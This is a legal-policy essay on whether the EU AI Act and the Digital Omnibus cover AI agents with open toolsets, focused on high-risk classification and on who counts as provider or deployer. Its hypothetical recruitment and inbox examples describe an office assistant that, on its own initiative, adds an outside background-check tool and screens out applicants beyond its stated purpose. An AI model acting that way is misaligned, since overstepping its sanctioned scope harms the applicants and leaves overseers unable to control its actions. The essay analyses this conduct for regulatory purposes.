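# Can existing AI regulation handle autonomous agents with open-ended toolsets?

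## What is an agent with an open toolset, and how does the EU AI Act work?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools, with limited human involvement. A tool is any outside software the agent can call, such as an email account, a database, a browser or a code interpreter. Some agents have an open toolset, meaning that the agent or its user can add tools after release or combine them in new ways. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, before such agents were in wide use. Its drafters modelled it on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and checks it against legal requirements before selling it. Lawyers and regulators are still working out how that scheme applies to a product that can gain abilities after it is sold.

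### How an agent works

Most current agents consist of a large language model running inside a loop of ordinary software. The user supplies a goal. The model breaks it into steps and produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which revises the plan and produces the next call, or stops and reports. An agent asked to move Thursday's meeting might, without further instructions, read the calendar, find that one participant is away on Friday, choose Monday and email everyone the new time.

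*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of agents that closely follow this loop: planning, calling outside tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, changing things in the outside world, and adjusting to results. It treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. For example, an agent that drafts a bad email can also send it, instead of leaving that decision to a person as a chatbot does.

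Errors can also build up across many steps, causing losses that no single wrong output accounts for. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

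The agents on sale are mostly built for a broad range of tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Nearly all 30 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the company that sells an agent is often not the one that made its model.

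Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that a tool server publishes each tool's name, description and inputs, and that an agent can query several servers and choose from all their tools. The chosen tool's server then executes the request and returns the result. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model relies on the name and description to select a tool, so a few lines of text from an outside developer can affect what the agent does.

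### Three degrees of openness

At the closed end, an agent chooses from a fixed list of tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found that this is the default among agents for benchmark tests, such as DARS-Agent and Moatless Tools, which load all their tools at the start. The developer can examine every tool but cannot predict the order in which the agent will call them.

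An agent can go beyond what its developer planned without any new tool, by combining the ones it has. Ten tools allow 100,000 different sequences of five calls, even before counting the inputs each call can take. A code interpreter widens the range much further, since it runs whatever program the model writes. Anthropic advertises Claude Code for coding, but Staufer and colleagues counted it as a general-purpose agent because it can do other work through code. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a design for personal agents, puts the limit of what an agent can do at "precisely the union of its available tools". That is accurate about what the agent can access, but it is a poor guide to risk because tools can do things together that none can do alone. For example, an agent with document search, a code interpreter and email can find job applications, rank the applicants and write to those it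 ranks highest.

The most open agents gain tools while they are running. A user can connect a new service. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may also add, remove or modify tools during a session and send a notice, after which the agent's software fetches the new list. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rebuilds its tool list at every call to the model, so in principle each call could involve different tools. OPENDEV, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), starts with no external tool definitions in the model's input and finds them by keyword search when a task calls for them. This is meant to save tokens (the units of text a model processes), since the definitions of 100 tools can take up 20,000 of them. The user still configures the servers that OPENDEV searches, so the user, not the developer, sets the limit on which tools it can find.

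Some agents write their own tools. In *OpenSage* (2026), the agent generates both the code of a new tool and its description, and the surrounding software checks the description and adds the tool to the active set. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) presents a similar system for laboratory instruments, arguing that experiments vary too much for any fixed library of tools. The system saves new tools to disk and reloads them after a restart, so the toolset grows from one session to the next. New tools go through the same consent steps and code scanning as the built-in ones, so an open toolset can still be controlled. Controls are weaker in public marketplaces, where users get tools that others have written. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) concludes that these marketplaces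 do not yet provide the security and maintenance signals that users need to choose between similar tools.

### The Act as product-safety law

The EU chose binding rules for AI, which Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators had issued. The rules vary with risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are the next level and carry the heaviest duties. Below them, Article 50 imposes transparency duties on systems that interact with people or generate content. All other systems are largely free of specific requirements.

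Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Or its provider can intend it for use in one of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III, which include education, employment and access to essential services. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

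Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must:

- run a risk-management process and govern the quality of the data;
- draw up technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give deployers usable instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must then show that the system meets these requirements, in a procedure the Act calls conformity assessment. For some systems this involves a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to test and certify, but for most categories in Annex III the provider does the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. Article 43(2), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page, prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8 of the annex. Employment is point 4, so a company that makes recruitment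 software assesses its own product.

Harmonised standards are meant to make this practicable by translating the Act's general requirements into European technical specifications. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but the standards are badly late. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

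The provider's duties continue after the sale. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) lists post-market monitoring as an ongoing requirement, under which the provider collects experience from use and checks whether the system needs correcting. The system needs a fresh assessment after a substantial modification, which is a later change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and many of the systems whose provider also makes the underlying model.

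### Models, systems and the people responsible

The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is the complete product, including the model, the interface, the instructions and the tool connections. An agent is a system, usually one that runs on a general-purpose model, so two sets of rules can apply to it at once. The model's maker has its own duties, which are heavier if the model poses systemic risk.

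The Act divides responsibility for a system mainly between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A software company that sells an assistant is its provider, and an employer that licenses it is a deployer, though a deployer can become a provider through what it does with the system.

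Most of these rules rely on the concept of intended purpose. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act also defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a change to that purpose can amount to a substantial modification. The Act starts from the use the provider has put in writing, but providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can arise from interaction with other systems.

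The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues regard this as a deliberate choice to regulate what systems do, regardless of their architecture. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the existing definitions of system and model are sufficient to cover agents, but calls its regulatory thinking on them "only preliminary". The term "Agentic AI" entered the Act in 2026, in a new annex of codes that notified bodies use to state which technologies they are competent to assess. The code adds no new duties for agents and has little bearing on recruitment systems, which need no notified body.

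### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act's rules take effect in stages, and the EU postponed the most important ones through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
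| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

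The delay for Annex III systems is sixteen months. The European Union justified it by citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, in recitals that do not mention agents.

A transitional rule delays the high-risk requirements further for some systems. If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The first unit's date counts for the whole type and model, so the provider can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For an agent already on the market that picks up new tools every week, whether the requirements apply before then will depend on whether new tools count as a significant change in design.

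### A recruitment example

Suppose an employer licenses an AI assistant that its provider built on another company's model and sells for general office work. The assistant comes with email, document search and code execution, and it can connect to new tools. A manager with a vacancy asks it to "help fill the post".

The assistant searches the company's documents and finds 200 CVs. It writes and runs a script to score them. It then connects to an outside background-check service, which nobody listed when the provider released the product, and uses the results to rule out some candidates. Finally, it emails interview invitations to five candidates and does not contact the other 195.

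All three degrees of openness appear in this task. Document search and email were on the original list of tools. The scoring script came from combining search with code execution, and the background check came from a tool that the assistant added while running. Each step is a plausible response to the manager's request, and each involves the assistant more in hiring.

Nannini and colleagues' taxonomy includes a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections and schedules interviews. They class it as high-risk because its provider built it for a use that Annex III names. The office assistant has done much the same work under a far more general description, and whether it is also high-risk depends on how Article 6 treats that description.

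Gardhouse and colleagues identify three tacit assumptions behind the Act's approach. They consider these workable for many conventional systems but "brittle" for agents. The first is that a system has a meaningful boundary when it goes into use. A provider needs that boundary to document and assess the product, so the office assistant's provider must know whether the background-check service is inside or outside it. The second is that a system's risk profile stays fairly stable, since otherwise an assessment before marketing would reveal little about the product a year later. The third is that the people involved have clearly separate roles, so that it is clear whether the model's maker, the assistant's provider or the employer must answer for the scoring script and the 195 applicants it ruled out.

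## When is an agent a high-risk system?

The European Commission applies the Act's existing definitions to agents, so an agent that qualifies as a high-risk system faces the same requirements as any other. How the high-risk test applies to agents is less settled, and the Commission's thinking is still preliminary. The Commission has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. In November 2026, the Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders that advises on the Act, was still discussing whether to take up agents as a topic (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

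The most detailed guidance so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission took comments until 23 July and had not adopted a final version by early December. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded and the software vendor Secure Privacy report that it plans to do so by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to start from it.

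### The two routes in Article 6

Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk only if the relevant law in Annex I requires a third-party conformity assessment.

The provider's intention matters here too. According to the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only add convenience, automation or better performance do not count, even inside a regulated product. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would not be a safety component, but software meant to stop the lift when a door fails would be. Few general-purpose agents will become high-risk in this way, but an agent sold to help doctors diagnose patients might, because it could itself be a medical device.

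Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the specific uses listed under Annex III's eight areas, unless an exemption applies. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can add to it by delegated act. Additions would do little to settle whether general agents are high-risk, because "general office work" is not the kind of use the annex lists.

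In its draft guidelines, the European Commission equates "intended to be used" with the intended purpose that the provider defines. If that purpose includes no use listed in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk by this route. The provider must assess this before the system goes on the market, so the test does not require that anyone has used it.

Human involvement does not take a system out of Annex III either. A hiring agent remains high-risk even if a manager approves every step of its work, since that approval is the oversight the Act requires for high-risk systems. Human involvement can matter only for the exemptions, where it may help to show that the system has a minor role.

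### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system intended for an Annex III use can still avoid the high-risk label if its provider intends it for at least one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as flagging contradictions in a finished report;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
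- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The provider decides for itself whether one of these exemptions applies. It must document this assessment before the sale and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the Digital Omnibus simplified but kept. A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment, require the provider to bring the system into compliance, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. If the exemption holds, neither the provider nor the deployer has any of the high-risk duties.

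A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemptions. Profiling means processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work, so much of what a hiring agent would do cannot be exempt. The Commission also wants the four conditions for exemption read narrowly. It considers scoring or ranking the material a person will use in a decision to be more than a narrow procedural task.

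Whether an agent is exempt or high-risk can depend on the wording of a prompt. One example in the draft is a system that writes job descriptions. The system is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and necessary qualifications, because writing them up is a narrow procedural task, but it is high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job. A general agent will do either, depending on the recruiter's prompt.

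### One architecture in several tiers

Because the test is based on purpose, two agents with the same design can fall into different tiers. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what organisations deploy them for. Their recruitment agent is high-risk, but it uses the same loop of planning and tool calls as agents in lower tiers.

In the Commission's examples, a system that compares CVs with job descriptions and ranks the candidates for a recruiter is high-risk, but one that makes much the same comparison to rank vacancies for a jobseeker is outside Annex III, because the jobseeker controls it and only the jobseeker sees the results. An agent with access to CVs and a jobs website could do both tasks without any change to its code.

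### Paragraph 12 and the broadly described agent

Classification is easy when the provider advertises a product that ranks job applicants. The office assistant's provider, however, has promised only help with general office work. On a literal reading of the Act's definition, this provider has not specified hiring as a use, so the assistant is not high-risk, whatever its customers do with it. Any provider could then avoid the heaviest duties by describing its product vaguely.

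Paragraph 12 of the draft is meant to prevent this. It covers everything the provider has written about the system, including instructions, contracts, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

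Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. A disclaimer does not help if other material contradicts it. For example, if the terms of service forbid use in hiring but the website shows a manager shortlisting candidates with the product, the product is high-risk.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may set a high bar for providers. It notes that many providers explicitly mention human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

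### Foreseeable use and foreseeable misuse

Paragraph 10 of the same draft seems to conflict with paragraph 12, under which foreseeability helps to bring a use within a system's intended purpose. In paragraph 10, the Commission notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose.

The two paragraphs are consistent if the provider's materials are considered first. If the materials clearly and consistently exclude hiring, a manager who uses the assistant to hire is misusing it. Even if the provider foresaw this misuse, that alone does not make the system high-risk. If the materials are broad and do not mention hiring, hiring is within the system's purpose and the manager is not misusing it. On this reading, foreseeability only strengthens a conclusion that already follows from the broad description. A footnote in the draft's employment chapter partly supports this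 reading. Under that footnote, a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed person's bid, provided its use does not amount to selecting or excluding that person.

This reading is open to legal challenge because Article 3 refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's materials, and it is hard to treat silence as specifying a use. A provider could argue in court that paragraph 12 rewrites the definition, and the court would be free to agree.

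Paragraph 12 is also weak in practice because it mostly covers how providers should describe the limits on use. It does not expressly require them to build any limits into the system. An assistant could therefore count as excluding recruitment while still ranking CVs for anyone who asks.

The newest ban in Article 5, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, uses a different test. According to the recitals of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the ban covers systems that providers intend for this purpose. It also covers systems where such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place, such as filters and abuse detection. A disclaimer alone is not enough. Article 6 has no equivalent foreseeability test for high-risk uses, and non-binding guidelines cannot add one.

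### When several systems count as one

A provider might also try to avoid the high-risk label by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. The draft therefore treats several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If a company sells a CV reader, a scoring module and an email module configured to work together on hiring, the combination is a high-risk system even if the email module would be exempt on its own. The European Commission extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

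The law firm Freshfields calls the exception to this rule limited. A component is exempt only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The draft is inconsistent about the rule's scope. Paragraph 75 applies it to agentic systems only if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90, on exemptions, omits this condition and could be read as denying them to anything that is part of an agentic system. (It refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, so the Commission presumably meant paragraph 75.) Read literally, paragraph 90 would make an interview scheduler high-risk if someone built it into an agent. Paragraph 75 is more sensible, and the final guidelines could repeat its condition in paragraph 90.

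A harder problem is that the rule assumes someone combined the parts for a purpose. This is true of a recruitment suite, but less clear for the office assistant, which connects to a background-check service halfway through a task. The provider did not know about the service, and the manager asked only for help filling a post. The draft explains how to classify the combination once someone intends it for hiring, but not whose intention counts when the agent makes the combination itself.

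### The recruitment assistant

The draft contains an example close to each step that the office assistant took. If each step were a separate product, the answers would differ:

| What the assistant did | Closest example in the draft | Classification of that example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found 200 CVs in the company's documents | Organising CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Scored the CVs with a script | Scoring and ranking candidates for recruiters | High-risk |
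| Ruled out candidates after a background check | Giving applicants risk scores based on their records and online activity | High-risk, with no exemption because it involves profiling |
| Emailed interview invitations | Scheduling interviews and sending reminders | Exempt |

The third answer depends on what the background-check service returns. If it only checked an official register to confirm that a candidate held a professional licence, it would be exempt as a narrow procedural task. The invitations would not stay exempt as part of the whole process, because they carry out a selection that the assistant has already made. This is true even if the manager can change the list before the emails go out. In the draft's ranking example, recruiters are free to override the scores, and the system is still high-risk.

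All this matters only if hiring is within the assistant's intended purpose. If the provider sells the assistant for general office work and never mentions hiring, paragraph 12 makes it high-risk, because document search, code execution and email make hiring feasible and foreseeable. The assistant is also high-risk if the terms of service exclude hiring but a demonstration video shows a manager using it to fill a vacancy.

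But if every document explicitly excludes hiring, the assistant is not high-risk and the manager has misused it, though the employer may take on the provider's duties by changing the assistant's purpose. In each case, the same code ranked the applicants, and the 195 who heard nothing are in the same position.

### Catching too many agents or too few

If regulators apply paragraph 12 strictly, most general agents could count as high-risk. Most agents on sale are built for a broad range of tasks, and their providers describe them broadly. A provider that excluded no uses would be responsible for a system deemed suitable for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and perhaps asylum claims. It would have to manage the risks of all these uses, even if nearly all its customers wanted meeting summaries. That would be hard for a small company, and any provider would have to spread its testing over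 uses that may never occur.

The opposite danger is that general agents escape the high-risk rules. A provider can avoid the presumption by consistently excluding the Annex III uses in its materials, which costs far less than a conformity assessment. Even if customers still use the agent for hiring, the provider then has no duty under those rules to manage the risks of that use, keep the required logs or design the agent so that people can oversee it.

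Providers seem more likely to escape the high-risk duties than to be caught by them, since paragraph 12 in effect sets out how to do so. Excluding hiring does have a commercial drawback, because the company can no longer advertise to recruiters, and regulators can check advertising fairly easily. But the providers most likely to be caught are those that sell openly to recruiters, which the Act would cover anyway, and those that are careless with their wording. A careful provider of an equally capable agent would avoid the duties.

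Classification would follow risk more closely if a provider's exclusion of high-risk uses counted only when the provider backed it with technical measures, as with the new ban in Article 5. Such measures would be hard to build for a general agent. The agent could refuse a direct request to rank job applicants, but a script that scores 200 documents against a list of criteria looks much the same whether the documents are CVs or supplier brochures.

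### Rules that apply to every agent

An agent that is not high-risk is still subject to the bans in Article 5. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. A sales agent that took advantage of a customer's age or disability to push them into ruinous purchases could violate the ban on exploitation. The Commission adds that providers may need to design safeguards into their agents to avoid such practices.

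The bans cover the use of a system as well as its sale, so a deployer can violate them regardless of how the provider describes the system. For example, an employer may not use an AI office assistant to infer employees' emotions from their faces on video calls, except for medical or safety reasons, even if the provider sold the assistant only for scheduling. Providers and deployers of all AI systems must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, a duty that the Digital Omnibus made less strict.

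Article 50 adds transparency duties, most of which have applied since 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must generally mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. According to the European Parliament's research note, certain providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

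In the recruitment example, Article 50 could help the five candidates who received invitations. If the assistant then emailed them to arrange interview times, they should learn that they were writing to an AI system. Article 50 would not help the other 195 applicants, because the assistant never contacted them. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them, but it applies only if the system is high-risk.

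## Who is the provider and who is the deployer?

When an agent is high-risk, most of the duties fall on its provider. Article 26 gives the deployer a shorter list, which includes following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. In the recruitment example, five parties had some part in ruling out the 195 applicants: the maker of the model, the vendor of the assistant, the employer, the HR manager who typed the request, and the operator of the background-check service. Whether the vendor or the employer is responsible for the hiring depends mostly on what the vendor wrote about hiring before the sale.

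### The five parties

Under Article 3(3), the vendor is the provider of the assistant, even though another company trained the underlying model. This is true whether or not anyone pays for the assistant.

The model maker is the provider of the model but not of the assistant. If one company makes both, it has both sets of duties, and a different authority may supervise it. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same undertaking as the model's maker. Outside customers who deploy those systems stay under national supervision. An employer that uses a model maker's own assistant could therefore answer to a national authority for its hiring, while the vendor answers to the AI Office for the product.

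The vendor or the employer could also become a model provider by retraining the model, though few will. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, summarises the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. A company that modifies a general-purpose model may become a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

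Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this threshold. Suppose the employer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 200,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. If the original training took 10^25 operations, the threshold is nearly 28,000 times higher. Connecting tools and writing prompts involve no training, so they cannot make anyone a model provider, although they can change what an agent does far more than fine-tuning would.

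The employer is a deployer under Article 3(4) because it uses the assistant under its own authority. The HR manager acts under the employer's authority and so has no separate role. If the manager had used a private subscription without telling anyone, it would be arguable whether the manager or the employer was the deployer. The exception for personal, non-professional use would not apply, because the manager would still be hiring for a company.

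The operator of the background-check service may fit neither definition. If the service only looks up names in a database, it is ordinary software, and the operator provides neither an AI system nor a model. If the service uses AI to score people, the operator is the provider of that scoring system, which is itself high-risk when sold for vetting job applicants. Even then, the operator's duties as a provider cover the scores but not how the assistant uses them.

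### Three ways to become a provider

Article 25(1) can turn a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification list the three situations:

- The company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that resells a hiring agent under its own brand would be an example, although the agency and the original provider can allocate the obligations differently by contract.
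- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 25(3) applies to high-risk AI systems that are safety components of products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The product's manufacturer counts as the AI system's provider if the system is placed on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name.

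The third situation matters most for general agents, and it requires no technical change. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company hasn't changed the underlying system, but it becomes the provider because it has given the system a purpose listed in Annex III.

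This rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so whether it applies depends partly on how the vendor markets the assistant. If the vendor's broad marketing doesn't exclude hiring, the assistant is high-risk from the start under the draft guidelines, and the vendor stays responsible as its provider. If the vendor clearly and consistently excludes hiring, an employer that uses the assistant for hiring can become the provider.

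| Party | Vendor leaves hiring open | Vendor clearly excludes hiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model maker | Provider of the model | Provider of the model |
| Assistant's vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a system that is not high-risk |
| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system, if it has changed the purpose |
| HR manager | No separate role | No separate role |
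| Background-check operator | At most a supplier to the vendor | At most a supplier to the employer |

A vendor might wrongly tell customers that a broadly marketed assistant is not high-risk. If an employer then used the assistant for hiring, the vendor could argue that the assistant "has not been classified as high-risk", in the words of Article 25(1)(c), and that the employer took over as provider. This argument is weak because the article requires the employer's change to make the system high-risk, and an assistant that was already high-risk when sold cannot become so later. Accepting the argument would also let the vendor benefit from its own mistake.

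### A general assistant in the HR department

Most employers will give all their staff, including HR, a general assistant rather than build a recruiting tool. In another of Schnurr's cases, HR staff screen and rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. He has the same doubt about a university whose teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers against those solutions by hand.

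The exemptions in Article 6(3) help a little. Summarising a document can be preparatory work, while systematically comparing candidates is close to the ranking that the Commission considers high-risk. But these distinctions apply to single tasks. Article 25(1)(c) also requires that someone has changed the system's intended purpose, and it is hard to say how many comparisons by how many employees amount to such a change.

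Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of keeping the heaviest duties for a limited set of uses. With a high threshold, a company could let its whole HR department rank candidates with the assistant and avoid the provider's duties by never making the practice official policy. It would be reasonable to treat the employer as a provider once it organises the use, for instance by giving recruiters a standard prompt or connecting the assistant to the applicant database. But the Act contains no such test, and Schnurr asks the AI Office for guidance on systems that drift into high-risk use through the everyday actions of staff.

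### When nobody chose a high-risk use

In the recruitment example, the manager asked for help with hiring. Suppose instead that the vendor has excluded use in hiring in all its materials and the employer's policy also forbids it. A manager back from leave tells the assistant to clear a shared inbox by answering whatever needs an answer and archiving the rest. The inbox contains 900 messages, including 60 applications for a job the company has advertised. The assistant finds the advertisement and compares each applicant with it to decide which applications need an answer. It then sends encouraging replies to eight applicants and archives the other 52 applications.

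The assistant filtered applications and evaluated candidates, both uses listed in Annex III, but it is hard to find anyone responsible as the provider of a high-risk system. Hiring was outside the vendor's intended purpose. The manager wanted an empty inbox, and the employer gave the assistant access to company email, as is ordinary for an office assistant. The assistant itself cannot be the provider, because Article 3(3) covers only people, companies, authorities and other bodies. On a literal reading, there is no such provider, and nobody had a duty under the high-risk rules to test the selection for bias or ensure a person could oversee it.

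Schnurr anticipates this kind of case, writing that an agent connected to an organisation's systems may take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose "even where no operator has explicitly deployed it for those purposes". He concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is not well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from a deliberate deployment choice. He argues that guidance should consider whether the provision can cover such purposes at all, and how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in whose environment it acts.

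One can object that somebody did make a choice. The employer connected the assistant to an inbox that receives job applications and let it send replies, and the manager set a goal and left the means to the assistant. On this argument, whoever gives an agent access and a goal has chosen everything the agent can reasonably be expected to do with them. This fits the definition of a deployer, which depends on authority over the system's use. It also means an employer couldn't escape the provider's duties by giving less specific instructions.

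This argument is convincing for the original example, where "help fill the post" is a request for help with recruitment and the assistant had access to the CVs. It is less convincing for the inbox example, because a provider must complete the conformity assessment before the system goes into use. An employer that becomes a provider through an unexpected step by the assistant is therefore in breach as soon as it becomes one. Almost any assistant with access to company email could take such a step, so the argument would also make almost every employer a potential provider of high-risk systems.

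Under the Digital Omnibus, a deployer violates the new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images only if it uses a system for the purpose of generating such images, and the recitals exclude accidental generation. A court could likewise read "modify the intended purpose" to require a deliberate act. The comparison is loose, though, because the ban prohibits a practice, while the rule on modifying the intended purpose allocates duties.

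A compromise would be to look at what the employer does after it learns that the assistant has been sorting applicants. The employer can call the first time an accident, but if it knowingly lets the sorting continue, it has decided that this is part of what the assistant is for. This fits the wording of Article 25(1)(c) better than treating access alone as a choice. But Article 26 does not require deployers to monitor systems that are not high-risk, so an employer that never checks may never find out.

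The Commission may settle some of this. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. The Commission also promises, in a footnote to the draft classification guidelines, more detailed explanations of the three situations in Article 25(1). It does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026.

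### Private users

A person who uses an agent in a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. A parent who asks a home assistant to find a childminder, for example, most likely has no duties as a deployer, even if the assistant reads 30 profiles, checks references and rejects 27 people, much as the office assistant did. Article 25(1) can also make any "other third party" a provider, which could in theory include a consumer who changes a system's purpose, but it would be strange to exempt the parent from the deployer's light duties and then impose the provider's heavy ones.

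The exception depends on the activity, not the type of account. A self-employed builder who uses the same home assistant to choose an apprentice is a deployer. Some customers of a consumer agent may therefore move in and out of the deployer's role in a single day, with no change to the product or the contract.

### What the first provider must hand over

Once an employer becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with the new one. The original text left the content of this duty vague. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council specified that it includes, where relevant:

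- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's requirements in Article 16;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

An employer would struggle to do a conformity assessment without this help, because it did not write the assistant's system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) and may not know how the vendor tested the assistant or where it tends to fail. Article 25(5) protects the vendor's trade secrets, so the employer may not get everything it asks for. The employer will also have to approach the vendor first. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and doubts that a provider with many customers could monitor what they all do.

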